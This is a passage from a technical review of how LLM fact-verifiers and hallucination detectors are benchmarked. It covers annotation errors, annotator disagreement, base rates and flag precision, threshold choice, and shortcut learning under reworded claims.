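Seo and colleagues also tested few-shot prompting, which means including solved examples in the prompt. They wrote nine examples, three each for supported, contradicted and otherwise unsupported claims. Eleven of the twelve LLMs improved on ClearFacts. The highest score was o1's 88.7%, up from 85.4% without examples. GPT-4o rose from 83.3% to 87.3%, and it scored between 86.4% and 87.4% with four other sets of examples, so the choice of examples made little difference.

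Part of the gain may come from a stricter definition of support in the few-shot prompt, rather than from the examples. Under the prompt without examples, strongly implied claims counted as supported, while the few-shot prompt told the LLM to reject a claim if any of its information was missing from the document. With the few-shot prompt, o1 became much stricter on ambiguous cases, accepting 60% of the contextual ones instead of 87%. A developer could add the stricter definition to a prompt without writing any examples.

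### Errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed

RAGTruth's annotators marked the passages in LLM answers that the source didn't support, but they seem to have missed many. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when other annotators rechecked 408 of the answers for a dataset called RAGTruth++, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865.

Yu and colleagues then reviewed the whole test set of 2,675 answers. An LLM flagged 1,546 answers where its judgement differed from the original labels, and two of the researchers checked each one. They also inspected 70 random answers that the LLM hadn't flagged and found that over 98% of those labels were correct. This extra check addresses a weakness in the ClearFacts method, though 70 is a small sample.

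The reviewers found errors in 676 answers that the original annotators had marked as clean. After the review, 1.68 times as many answers were marked as containing a hallucination. If the reviewers cleared few of the answers that were already marked, these figures imply that the marked share rose from about 37% to about 62%.

Many of the new errors are small. In one case, the source says that an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the LLM wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". In another, the LLM changed a plaintiff's name from Joe Doe to John Doe. In a third, the source tentatively discusses whether a fraternity could sue a magazine, and the LLM presented this reasoning as settled fact.

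Missed errors like these lower the scores of careful verifiers. Yu and colleagues added 3,540 passages to the labelled errors, and RAGTruth contributes 16,371 test sentences to LLM-AggreFact. If each new passage fell in a different one of those sentences, a verifier that caught them all would be marked wrong on over a fifth of the sentences labelled as supported. Its balanced accuracy could not exceed about 89%, below the 90.5% that nimble-v4-max scores on the original labels. Some sentences probably contain several of the new passages, so the real limit is higher. Still, a very high score on RAGTruth may come partly from overlooking the same small errors as the annotators.

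Seo and colleagues' RAGTruth sample looks quite different, with 50 supported claims both before and after cleaning and seven ambiguous examples out of 100. They checked single sentences, while Yu and colleagues checked whole answers, where one small error is enough to change the label. The filter for vague claims may also have contributed to the difference, because it rejected 85 of 100 RAGTruth sentences in a separate test.

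LLM annotators can make the opposite mistake. *LEMON* (2026) extends RAGTruth with answers from three more LLMs and uses the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B to label them. In a checked sample, the model mostly marked too much text as hallucinated, especially in answers written as lists, and rarely missed a clear hallucination.

### What the annotators saw

Some labels are reasonable for the text the annotator read but not for the text the verifier receives. Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied this in *AttributionBench*, across seven datasets of claims with cited evidence. Annotators had often read the whole web page and the earlier sentences of the answer, while the verifier received only a short extract.

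Li and colleagues examined 321 errors by GPT-3.5 and attributed 26.8% of them to problems with the extract or the label. The extract was ambiguous or left out information needed for the decision in 15.6% of the errors, and the label was doubtful in 11.2%. They point out that these are shares of the model's errors, not of all labels. GPT-3.5 averaged about 73% macro F1, so these problems would affect very roughly 7% of all claims.

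One of their ambiguous cases is the claim that Kellie Pickler won season 16 of *Dancing with the Stars*. The evidence, an article about that season, says that "Pickler" and her partner won. The annotators labelled the claim unsupported because the extract gives only a surname, while GPT-3.5 classified it as supported.

Li and colleagues' own verdicts are also open to question. In one example they give of a doubtful label, annotators marked the claim that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002 as "supported". Li and colleagues say the extract cannot support this claim. But the extract says that by 2026, Ireland will not have played in the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier", which means 2002, so the annotators' label seems to be right.

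Adding the user's question or the full answer to GPT-3.5's input didn't raise its average score. When given the question, it sometimes rejected a supported claim because the evidence didn't answer the question. The rest of the web page might have been more useful, but Li and colleagues didn't report testing that.

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) tests more clearly how much the source text affects the labels. Two LLMs labelled each of 800 reviewer claims about scientific papers twice, once from the authors' discussion with the reviewers and once from the paper itself, and a person settled their disagreements. There were four possible labels, and only 175 claims received the same one both times. From the discussions, 84 claims were labelled "not determined", compared with 359 from the papers.

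Two people also labelled 300 of the claims by hand, apparently from the discussions, and agreed almost perfectly. Yet verifiers that received passages from the papers matched these labels only 23% to 34% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. A fair test therefore requires both consistent labels and annotators who read the same text as the verifier.

### How often do annotators disagree?

Some claims have no single correct label, even when all annotators read the same text. Glockner, Staliūnaitė and colleagues (2024), in *AMBIFC*, measured this on claims made from real search queries. They paired each claim with Wikipedia passages and collected at least five annotations for most pairs that might contain evidence. Annotators could label a pair as supported, refuted or neutral, and could also mark it as uncertain.

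Krippendorff's α measures agreement between annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It was 0.815 for the pairs that nobody had marked as uncertain, although many of these were easy because the passage was irrelevant. Among those with at least five annotations, α was 0.553. For the uncertain pairs, which made up just over half of the dataset, it was 0.206.

Careless annotation explains little of this. The researchers reviewed a sample of the annotation tasks and found that about 3% broke the guidelines. Disagreement was more common when the reader had to interpret a vague word, fill in a missing condition or decide whether something very likely was certain enough.

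| Claim | Passage | Supported | Neutral | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-eared sliders can live in the ocean | These turtles spend the winter in ponds or shallow lakes | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| You cannot have a skunk as a pet | Keeping skunks is legal in Britain | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Gibraltar coins can be used in the UK | The coins match British ones in size and sometimes circulate in Britain | 1 | 4 | 2 |
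| It is rare to have 6 wisdom teeth | Most adults have four, but more are possible | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Document-claim verifiers avoid some of this disagreement because they merge "neutral" and "refuted" into "unsupported". All six annotators then agree about the turtles, and six of seven agree about the skunks and the coins. Annotators are still closely split on the claim about wisdom teeth because they disagree about whether a likely conclusion counts as support.

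A benchmark that keeps only the most common label discards the annotators' other opinions. On the uncertain pairs, with three labels, a verifier that always gave the most common label would match only 66.9% of the individual annotations.

Recent benchmarks report a wide range of label quality. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, annotators were about 77% accurate on their own after two rounds of training and 89% accurate when two agreed, so the benchmark takes a majority vote. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had two more people relabel 50 claims from a Japanese benchmark, and all three sets of labels matched on 94%. But the new annotators received the exact passage that the original annotators had relied on, so they didn't have to find the evidence themselves.

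### How can two datasets label the same pair differently?

Suppose a document states that a museum in Lyon opened in 1998, and the claim is that a French museum opened in 1998. The correct label depends on the dataset's rules. The claim is supported if the rules allow common knowledge, but unsupported if every detail must come from the document, because the document never mentions France.

Real datasets differ in several such rules:

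- **True additions.** *RAGTruth* (2024) counts information missing from the source as a hallucination even if it may be true. It marks such cases separately so that users can apply a more lenient rule.
- **Missing values.** Some RAGTruth sources are data records with blank fields. If a restaurant's record has a blank for outdoor seating and the LLM writes that there is none, *RAGTruth* counts this as a hallucination and marks it separately.
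- **Unsourced remarks.** *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* has a label called "Supplementary" for some sentences, and counts these as faithful even though it doesn't class them as supported.
- **Time.** Niwa and colleagues judge each claim as of a stated date, because a claim about who runs a company can be true one year and false the next.
- **Combining votes.** Niwa and colleagues let one annotator who finds support outvote two who find too little evidence, on the grounds that the first has pointed to a passage. A majority vote would give the opposite label.
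- **Cut-offs.** Annotators of SummEval, a set of news summaries, rated consistency from 1 to 5, as *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes. Anyone who converts such ratings into two labels has to decide which scores count as consistent.

These differences limit how well a single verifier can do across datasets. Imagine two datasets whose rules give opposite labels to a fraction d of all document-claim pairs, and suppose both datasets contain the same pairs. A verifier that doesn't know which dataset a pair comes from must give the same verdict both times, so it is wrong once on every disputed pair. Its mean accuracy over the two datasets can't exceed

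1 − d/2.

If the rules conflict on 20% of the pairs, the limit is 90%, even if both sets of annotators followed their rules perfectly. This conflict is an example of concept shift. Training or tuning a verifier on one dataset teaches it that dataset's rules, which can raise its score there and lower it elsewhere. A low transfer score may therefore mean that the verifier learned a different definition of support, even if it reads documents well.

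### Scoring against soft labels

Instead of forcing a single answer, a benchmark can keep all the votes. A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each option. For the claim about wisdom teeth, it would be 60% supported, 40% neutral and 0% refuted. Glockner and colleagues trained models to predict these shares and scored them by how close they came:

score = 1 − ½ × (the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares).

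With only two labels, the measure simplifies to 1 − |p − q|, where p is the verifier's support score and q is the share of annotators who chose "supported". It therefore favours less certain scores when annotators disagree. In the wisdom teeth example, q is 0.6, so a verifier that gives p = 1 scores 0.6, while one that gives p = 0.7 scores 0.9.

Training on soft labels instead of single labels raised the average score from 0.765 to 0.826. Including ambiguous examples in training also helped. A model trained on the whole dataset scored 0.751 on the uncertain pairs, while one trained only on the clear pairs scored 0.642. Training on the whole dataset slightly lowered the score on the clear pairs, from 0.928 to 0.905.

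Soft labels are expensive because each claim needs several annotations. Niwa and colleagues spent about $7.50 per claim on a benchmark with three annotators. Using fewer annotators can hide disagreement. Glockner and colleagues estimate that if they had asked only two people about an uncertain pair, up to 20.9% of the time they would have wrongly concluded that everyone judged it neutral. Soft labels also can't show whether a minority vote reflects a reasonable reading or a careless mistake, so annotators still need clear rules and some checking.

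## How does the share of unsupported claims affect training and scores?

The share of unsupported claims in the training data affects how readily a verifier rejects a claim, and the share in the test data affects how often its rejections are correct. On RAGTruth, where 8% of the claims are unsupported, only about one in three of GauntletScore's "unsupported" verdicts is correct. On REVEAL, where 77% are unsupported, nearly all of these verdicts are correct. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy barely reflects this difference, at 87.8% on RAGTruth and 90.6% on REVEAL.

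### Label balance in LLM-AggreFact

The next table gives GauntletScore's results and the label counts in LLM-AggreFact's test split, both reported in *GauntletScore*. A flag is an "unsupported" verdict. The last column gives the share of flags that are correct, calculated from the label counts and the published TPR and TNR.

| Dataset | Supported | Unsupported | Share unsupported | Balanced accuracy | Correct flags |
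|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 15,102 | 1,269 | 8% | 87.8% | 34% |
| AggreFact-CNN | 501 | 57 | 10% | 76.5% | 57% |
| TofuEval-MeetB | 622 | 150 | 19% | 80.4% | 60% |
| ExpertQA | 2,971 | 731 | 20% | 60.0% | 27% |
| TofuEval-MediaS | 554 | 172 | 24% | 74.7% | 68% |
| ClaimVerify | 789 | 299 | 27% | 77.5% | 65% |
| LFQA | 1,121 | 790 | 41% | 89.3% | 86% |
| AggreFact-XSum | 285 | 273 | 49% | 75.0% | 70% |
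| WiCE | 111 | 247 | 69% | 81.9% | 88% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 376 | 1,190 | 76% | 80.9% | 91% |
| REVEAL | 400 | 1,310 | 77% | 90.6% | 99% |

Plain accuracy is nearly useless on the most imbalanced datasets. A verifier that accepts every summary in AggreFact-CNN has an accuracy of 89.8% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. GauntletScore and its Reader A both judge 509 of the 558 summaries correctly (91.2%), but GauntletScore's balanced accuracy is nine points higher because it catches more of the unsupported summaries.

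### How often is a flag correct?

GauntletScore accepts 84.9% of RAGTruth's supported claims and catches 90.8% of the unsupported ones. Its flags on that dataset are therefore:

- Correct flags: 90.8% of 1,269 ≈ 1,152
- False flags: 15.1% of 15,102 ≈ 2,280

Only 1,152 of the 3,432 flags (34%) are correct. The verifier wrongly rejects a fairly small share of supported claims, but RAGTruth has twelve times as many supported claims as unsupported ones. On REVEAL, where the TPR is 96.0% and the TNR is 85.3%, the same calculation gives 1,117 correct flags and 16 false ones.

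The share of correct flags is the verifier's precision on unsupported claims. If u is the share of claims that are unsupported, then

flag precision = u × TNR / [u × TNR + (1 − u) × (1 − TPR)].

Dividing the correct flags by the false ones gives a simpler form:

correct flags per false flag = [u / (1 − u)] × [TNR / (1 − TPR)].

The first factor depends only on the label balance, and the second only on the verifier's error rates. The factors are 0.084 and 6.0 for RAGTruth, which gives about one correct flag for every two false ones. For REVEAL they are 3.3 and 21, which gives about 70 correct flags for each false one. With REVEAL's error rates and RAGTruth's label balance, 64% of flags would be correct, compared with 95% with RAGTruth's error rates and REVEAL's label balance. Label balance therefore accounts for more of the gap between the two benchmarks than the error rates do.

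Balanced accuracy does not show this effect because it does not depend on u, the share of unsupported claims. It gives the two labels equal weight, as if half of the claims were unsupported. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) likewise distinguishes precision, which depends on the base rate (the share of positive cases), from summaries of the ROC curve, which do not.

Acceptances follow the opposite pattern. On RAGTruth, 99% of the claims that GauntletScore accepts are supported, but so are 92% of all claims in the dataset. On REVEAL, only two-thirds of the claims it accepts are supported, because most claims in that dataset are unsupported and it accepts 15% of those.

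Unsupported claims can be much rarer in real use than in any of these datasets. *HalluPeer* (2026) tests detectors on 1,161 real peer reviews, of which annotators found hallucinations in 20. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B model caught all 20 but flagged 272 reviews, so only 7% of its flags were correct. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the clean reviews, or about three, so roughly 85% of its flags were correct. Their balanced accuracies differed by only three points (89% and 92%), even though a person would have to check 272 reviews flagged by Qwen and about 20 flagged by Claude.

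When errors are this rare, the verifier's false flags matter more than its misses. *HALLMARK* (2026) studies tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are invented, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct. The formula above then implies that GPT-5.1 is only about twice as likely to flag an invented reference as a real one.

*HALLMARK* adds that the ranking of tools stays the same at any base rate. This is true for flag precision if the tools' error rates don't change, because changing the base rate multiplies every tool's ratio of correct to false flags by the same factor. But a ranking by balanced accuracy can differ from a ranking by flag precision. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two judges look for policy violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contain one.

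| | Violations caught | False flags | Flag precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 133 | 32% | 81% |
| Judge B | 47 | 69 | 41% | 75% |

Judge B's flags would be more reliable at any base rate, but Collot and colleagues prefer judge A because they want to compare how often different LLMs break a policy. The measured difference between two LLMs is the true difference multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, which is 0.61 for judge A and 0.49 for judge B. Balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as this factor, so it suits this comparison. Someone who has to read every flagged response might reasonably choose judge B.

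Low flag precision can come from a detector's errors as well as from a low base rate. In *HalluDetect* (2025), a test on a legal chatbot, the detector LettuceDetect found 97% of the hallucinations, but only 31% of its flags were correct. A version of the HalluDetect system that uses GPT-4o-mini found 94%, with 54% of its flags correct. The base rate was the same for both, so the difference in precision must come from their errors, and the figures imply that LettuceDetect raised almost three times as many false flags. *HalluDetect* attributes the false flags to the chatbot's suggestions, questions and common-sense remarks, which detectors built for single answers wrongly flagged as hallucinations.

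### Noise from small classes

A dataset with few claims of one label gives a noisy balanced accuracy, however many it has of the other. Each class determines half of a dataset's balanced accuracy, and the leaderboard averages eleven datasets. One verdict on a class of n claims therefore changes the average by

100 / (2 × 11 × n) percentage points.

Each unsupported news summary in AggreFact-CNN counts for 0.08 points, while each supported claim in RAGTruth counts for 0.0003. One such summary therefore counts as much as 265 of the RAGTruth claims.

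GauntletScore's 95% interval on AggreFact-CNN is 69.8% to 83.0%, and almost all of its width comes from the 57 unsupported summaries. If errors on different claims are independent, AggreFact-CNN accounts for about a third of the sampling variance in GauntletScore's overall average, though it supplies only 2% of the benchmark's test claims. RAGTruth supplies 56% of the claims but accounts for less than 1% of the variance. A few hundred more unsupported news summaries would therefore make the leaderboard more precise, while thousands more RAGTruth sentences would hardly help.

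The results on peer reviews are even noisier, because each of the 20 flawed reviews changes the catch rate by five percentage points. A detector that catches all 20 could have a true catch rate as low as about 83%, so the test can't show that the fine-tuned model misses fewer hallucinations than Claude.

### How a verifier learns the base rate

Standard training rewards a verifier for giving each claim a score close to the probability that it is supported. That probability depends partly on the base rate in the training data. In an ideal case, the verifier learns

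odds of support = (supported claims per unsupported claim in training) × (strength of the evidence).

The strength of the evidence is how many times as common such a document-claim pair is among supported claims as among unsupported ones. Suppose the training data have twelve supported claims for every unsupported one, as RAGTruth's test sentences do. If a pair is equally common among both, the strength is 1, so the odds that the claim is supported are 12 to 1 and the score is 12/13, or 0.92. The verifier accepts the claim even though the evidence favours neither label. To score below 0.5, a pair has to be more than twelve times as common among unsupported claims as among supported ones.

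A verifier trained mostly on supported claims becomes biased towards accepting claims. This bias raises plain accuracy on data with the same label balance, but it hurts performance on data where half of the claims are unsupported. The verifier will accept many of those claims despite good evidence against accepting them. A verifier trained mostly on unsupported claims will instead reject too many claims.

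In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) found both biases in detectors that mark hallucinated passages within a response. A Llama 2 model trained on RAGTruth predicted low hallucination rates for all the sets of summaries they tested, including those with many more hallucinations. A detector trained on PsiloQA, a question-answering dataset in which 96% of the training examples contain a hallucination, marked too much text in answers with few hallucinations.

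The table shows precision and recall (%) on five of their test sets. Precision is the share of text marked by the detector that annotators also marked, and recall is the share of hallucinated text that the detector found. LettuceDetect was also trained on RAGTruth.

| Test set | Hallucinated words | Llama 2 trained on RAGTruth | LettuceDetect | PsiloQA detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth summaries | 3% | 85 / 84 | 70 / 72 | 3 / 22 |
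| RAGTruth answers | 4% | 87 / 87 | 84 / 84 | 5 / 17 |
| FaithBench summaries | 15% | 35 / 32 | 35 / 31 | 16 / 62 |
| Mu-SHROOM answers | 33% | 37 / 76 | 37 / 88 | 46 / 92 |
| Zhou summaries | 47% | 40 / 42 | 52 / 75 | 47 / 89 |

The PsiloQA detector does best where hallucinations are common, as expected, since it marks a lot of text. Its high scores there are partly due to the use of F1 as the measure. Annotators found hallucinations in 91% of the Zhou summaries, and the detector's F1 for whole sentences was 0.91. Most of these summaries are probably one sentence long, so a rule that flagged everything would score about the same.

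Base rates can't explain all the differences in the table. LettuceDetect was trained on the same dataset as the Llama 2 model, but it found 75% of the hallucinated text in the Zhou summaries, while the Llama 2 model found 42%. The Llama 2 model also seems to mark too much text in the Mu-SHROOM answers, where its recall is twice its precision. The test sets also differ in their texts and annotation rules, and the Zhou summaries were written by models older than today's LLMs. A fairer test would retrain one detector on the same kind of examples while varying the share of unsupported claims, which Huang and Lane did not do.

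The share of unsupported text also depends on whether the labels apply to responses, sentences or words. In RAGTruth, the original annotators marked a hallucination in more than a third of the responses, but only 8% of the sentences in LLM-AggreFact's version are unsupported, and only 3% to 4% of the words are hallucinated. Data that look balanced by response can therefore be very unbalanced for a model that judges sentences or words.

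A prompted LLM doesn't learn the share of unsupported claims in a particular verification dataset, but it can still flag too much or too little. Without reasoning, Qwen3-4B often marked text in responses that had no annotated hallucinations. Reasoning raised its average F1 on those responses from 0.13 to 0.67. A small OLMo 3 model rarely marked anything, and reasoning raised its F1 on hallucinated responses from 0.28 to 0.39. GPT-5-mini with reasoning varied less from task to task than any of the trained detectors.

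### Thresholds also carry a base rate

A threshold can depend on the base rate even if the developer never trains the verifier. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, tested six detection methods on answers by four small LLMs in three domains, where 2.5%, 74% and 93% of the answers were wrong. For each method, Cherif chose the threshold with the best F1 in one domain and applied it to the others. The table shows the average F1, with wrong answers as the positive class. The last row gives the F1 of flagging every answer, which follows from the base rates.

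| Threshold chosen on | Commonsense (2.5% wrong) | Open-domain (74% wrong) | Scientific (93% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Open-domain | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Scientific | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None (flag everything) | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Thresholds from the open-domain and scientific answers seem to transfer well to each other but badly to the commonsense answers. Cherif concludes that class frequency mainly explains this pattern. The last row is stronger evidence for this than the transfer scores, because flagging every answer beats the chosen thresholds in both domains where most answers are wrong. The F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 in those domains is therefore no evidence that the methods can tell right answers from wrong ones.

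These results are only indirect evidence about document-claim verifiers. The labels came from answer keys, and several of the methods measure disagreement between repeated answers without using a document. The commonsense domain had only five wrong answers out of 200. But the problem with F1 applies to any verifier. If most of the tuning examples are positive, the threshold with the best F1 will usually flag nearly everything. Tuning for balanced accuracy avoids this, because flagging everything always scores 50%.

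### Balancing the training data

Developers can stop a verifier from learning an unwanted base rate through balanced sampling, which means training it on equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. They can either discard examples of the common label or repeat examples of the rare one. With RAGTruth's test proportions, discarding would remove 92% of the supported claims. Repeating keeps them, but each unsupported claim then appears about twelve times, and the model may memorise it.

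Class weights make mistakes on the rare label count for more without changing the data. Weighting each unsupported claim twelve times as heavily has the same average effect on training as repeating it twelve times. Both methods shift the model's starting odds that a claim is supported from 12:1 to about even, but neither adds a new kind of error for the model to learn from.

For this reason, Huang and Lane warn that balancing the classes is not enough. They recommend collecting more examples of rare error types, and either preserving the proportions expected in use or modelling them explicitly. Their recommendation is plausible, but they base it on the biases they observed rather than on a comparison of training methods.

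Synthetic data can solve both problems, because developers can produce as many new unsupported claims as they need. About 54% of MiniCheck's synthetic examples are unsupported, as are half of HalluGuard's training claims. These proportions suit a threshold of 0.5 and a benchmark that uses balanced accuracy. But a verifier trained on them will produce many false flags if a user applies it to text with few errors.

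### Choosing a threshold

A developer can also correct for the base rate after training by moving the threshold. In the ideal case above, the best threshold for balanced accuracy equals the share of supported claims in the training data. A verifier trained on twelve supported claims for every unsupported one should therefore accept a claim only if it scores above 0.92.

A score can be converted from one base rate to another by the same reasoning. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. If the verifier learned from text with 12 supported claims for every unsupported one, and the new text has equal numbers of both, the corrected odds are 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75. This is a score of 0.43, so the claim is now labelled unsupported instead of supported. The correction requires calibrated scores and a known base rate in the new text. It also assumes that the new text differs from the training data only by label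 shift, which is rarely true.

Tuning the threshold on labelled claims requires fewer assumptions. *MiniCheck* compares a fixed threshold, at the midpoint of each verifier's score range, with thresholds tuned separately on each dataset's development split. The table shows mean balanced accuracy (%) on the original ten datasets of LLM-AggreFact.

| Verifier | Fixed threshold | Tuned per dataset | Gain |
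|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-CV | 62.1 | 71.3 | 9.2 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5 | 69.4 | 2.9 |
| SummaC-ZS | 67.9 | 70.4 | 2.5 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 72.2 | 1.8 |
| MiniCheck-RBTA | 72.7 | 73.7 | 1.0 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 0.4 |

Tuning helped SummaC-CV most, raising its balanced accuracy on FactCheck-GPT from 53.4%, close to chance, to 74.3%. Its scores must already have ranked the claims fairly well, but the midpoint was the wrong cutoff. With tuning, SummaC-CV also overtook both QAFactEval and SummaC-ZS.

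MiniCheck-FT5 gained little on average from tuning the threshold, and its score fell on four of the ten datasets. One reason is that the development splits are small. The one for AggreFact-CNN has 459 summaries, of which only about 60 are unsupported, so a few unusual ones can move the threshold. Another is that most verifiers give scores near the ends of their range, as *MiniCheck* points out, so moderate changes to the threshold affect few claims.

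The fixed threshold is the better test of transfer, but the tuned results help diagnose poor scores. A large gain from tuning means that the verifier can separate the two labels but its threshold is badly set, which a modest number of new labelled examples may fix. If the tuned score is also low, the user needs a different verifier or better training data. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination detection research, recommends that studies report how they set thresholds along with the score so that readers can tell these cases apart.

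### When is a balanced test set useful?

A balanced test set makes good use of a limited labelling budget. Suppose a developer can label 200 claims and the verifier catches 75% of unsupported ones (its true negative rate, or TNR). If only 20 of the labelled claims are unsupported, the 95% margin of error on the TNR is about 19 percentage points either way. With 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims, it is about 8.5 points. *GauntletScore* tested its most expensive reader on a balanced sample of the benchmark, with 272 claims per dataset split as evenly between supported and unsupported as each dataset allowed.

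A balanced set makes flags look too reliable when unsupported claims are rare in real use. With GauntletScore's error rates on RAGTruth, 86% of flags would be correct in a balanced set, compared with 34% at the dataset's own label balance. At the same error rates, macro F1 would be 88% in the balanced set and 70% in the original. Users therefore need to recalculate the share of flags that are correct for the rate of unsupported claims they expect.

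Scores also depend on how developers balance the set. Discarding supported claims at random leaves the expected TPR and TNR unchanged. Adding planted errors, which may be easier to catch, can raise the TNR. Using another verifier to search for unsupported claims can also raise it, because the set will then contain mostly errors that such verifiers can find.

Even balanced accuracy is not fully independent of the share of unsupported claims, although that share does not appear in its formula. GauntletScore catches 85% to 93% of unsupported claims on the five datasets where they make up at least 41% of claims. On the other six, it catches 58% to 73%, except on RAGTruth, where it catches 91%. Readers A and B show a similar pattern. A careful LLM may make fewer errors, and those errors may be harder to spot, which would lower the TNR on datasets with few unsupported claims.

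Wrong labels could produce the same pattern. Suppose annotators mistakenly mark 2% of supported claims as unsupported and make no other errors. If 100 of 1,000 claims are truly unsupported, annotators would mark 118 as unsupported, 18 of them wrongly, and a perfect verifier would have a measured TNR of only 85%. If 750 are truly unsupported, there would be just five wrong labels, and the measured TNR would be 99%. Annotators therefore need to check the claims they mark as unsupported more carefully when such claims are rare.

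## Which claims and documents do verifiers get wrong?

Verifiers do worst when a claim's wording doesn't reliably indicate whether the document supports it, and when the evidence is spread out or takes several steps to combine. A verifier that scored well on other datasets can do poorly on one with many such claims.

Some of these failures come from shortcut learning, in which a verifier relies on something that usually accompanies support, such as words that appear in both the claim and the document, without checking for support itself. Others occur because the verifier lacks an ability, such as combining facts from two pages. Training on examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer can make a verifier stop relying on it, but a missing ability calls for a stronger model or training in that skill.

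### Claims that copy and claims that paraphrase

Godbole and Jia measured how word overlap between a claim and its document affects the error rates of five verifiers. They used ROUGE-2 precision, which is the share of the claim's pairs of adjacent words that also occur in the document.

| Claim | Word pairs found in the document | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry to Skerry Island sank on Thursday | 6 of 7 (86%) | unsupported |
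| A boat went down when it hit some rocks | 0 of 8 (0%) | supported |

A verifier that went by overlap alone would get both claims wrong.

Godbole and Jia sorted the claims in LLM-AggreFact's development set into five groups by task, then split each group into five bins by how much the claims overlapped with their documents. On summaries and long answers, the verifiers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied heavily from the document. They also rejected more of the supported claims that shared few word pairs with the document. The pattern held for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three MiniCheck models, so it isn't specific to one training recipe.

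Two sets of news summaries show how large the effect may be. Summaries in AggreFact-CNN copy long stretches of the article, while those in AggreFact-XSum summarise it in one sentence, in different words. The table gives TPR and TNR (%) from Godbole and Jia's published error rates.

| Verifier | CNN: TPR | CNN: TNR | XSum: TPR | XSum: TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97.8 | 28.8 | 72.3 | 78.6 |
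| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 94.0 | 30.5 | 71.6 | 74.7 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 90.0 | 40.7 | 73.4 | 63.4 |

GPT-4 Turbo accepted nearly all the supported CNN summaries but caught only 29% of the unsupported ones, compared with 79% on XSum. The two sets differ in how much the summaries copy from their source documents, but the CNN summaries are also longer, so the gap may not be due to copying alone.

These results also don't prove that verifiers judge claims by the words they share with the document, because the claims they get wrong may just be harder. An unsupported claim with high overlap usually contains one small error, which a careful human reader could also miss. A heavily reworded claim often requires some inference, and annotators may disagree about how much to allow. Seo and colleagues classified 68 clear mistakes by large LLMs and found that 32 came from missing a fine detail of the claim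 and 25 from misreading the evidence. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to vary a claim's wording independently of whether the document supports it.

### Changing the wording but not the meaning

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six scoring methods, including SummaC-CV, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a prompted GPT-4o-mini. To sort summaries by difficulty, they trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap. They called a summary easy if the classifier was confidently right about it and hard if it was confidently wrong. All six methods did worse on the hard summaries. Wrongly labelled summaries would also tend to land in the hard group, so verifier errors may not explain the whole drop.

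Their next test avoids this problem. They took summaries with known errors, each paired with a version that a person had minimally corrected. GPT-4 rewrote the summaries in ways meant to preserve their meaning. A good score should rise after a correction and stay about the same after a rewording. For most methods, adding a random sentence from the source to a faulty summary raised the score about as much as correcting the error did, or more. MiniCheck's score often fell when a rewording used negation, such as changing "mistakenly believed" that a test was on a certain day to "did not realize" that it wasn't. GPT-4o-mini's scores were the most stable.

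Adding an empty phrase such as "the document discusses", or a sentence asserting that the document backs the summary, raised the scores of SummaC-CV, AlignScore and MiniCheck by roughly 0.10 to 0.15 on average. Ramprasad and Wallace give two examples, picked because the increases were large. AlignScore's score for a claim about the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76, which would change the verdict, and MiniCheck's score for another claim rose from 0.005 to 0.49, just short of the usual threshold. Most claims score close to 0 or 1, so the average increase probably changes few verdicts. But these additions don't make a claim any better supported, so the increase is good evidence of shortcut learning.

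The problem also appears with longer texts. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) made seven kinds of meaning-preserving edit to long summaries and found that some of the six methods it tested were much more sensitive to these edits than others.

In *FACTEVAL*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) changed FEVER claims in 16 ways but left the evidence unchanged. The table shows two models' accuracy (%) at choosing among three labels. Mistral 7B is a small LLM prompted with a few solved examples, and BERT is an older model trained on FEVER.

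| Change to the claim | Mistral 7B | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 94.0 |
| Numbers written as words | 81.8 | 81.6 |
| Adjectives replaced by synonyms | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 74.6 | 71.9 |
| Words put in random order | 59.9 | 73.2 |
| A quarter of letters replaced by look-alike digits or symbols | 51.7 | 51.7 |

The large drops come from changes that rarely occur in LLM output, so they matter more for checking social-media posts. Scrambling the words can also change who did what to whom, so that the original label no longer applies. The smaller drops are doubtful too. BERT lost 12 points when numbers were written as words, but most FEVER claims probably contain no number, so some other difference between the original and altered test sets may be partly responsible.

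Training BERT on altered claims raised its accuracy on claims with look-alike characters from 51.7% to 79.0%, but its accuracy on claims with swapped letters stayed at 71.9%.

### Numbers

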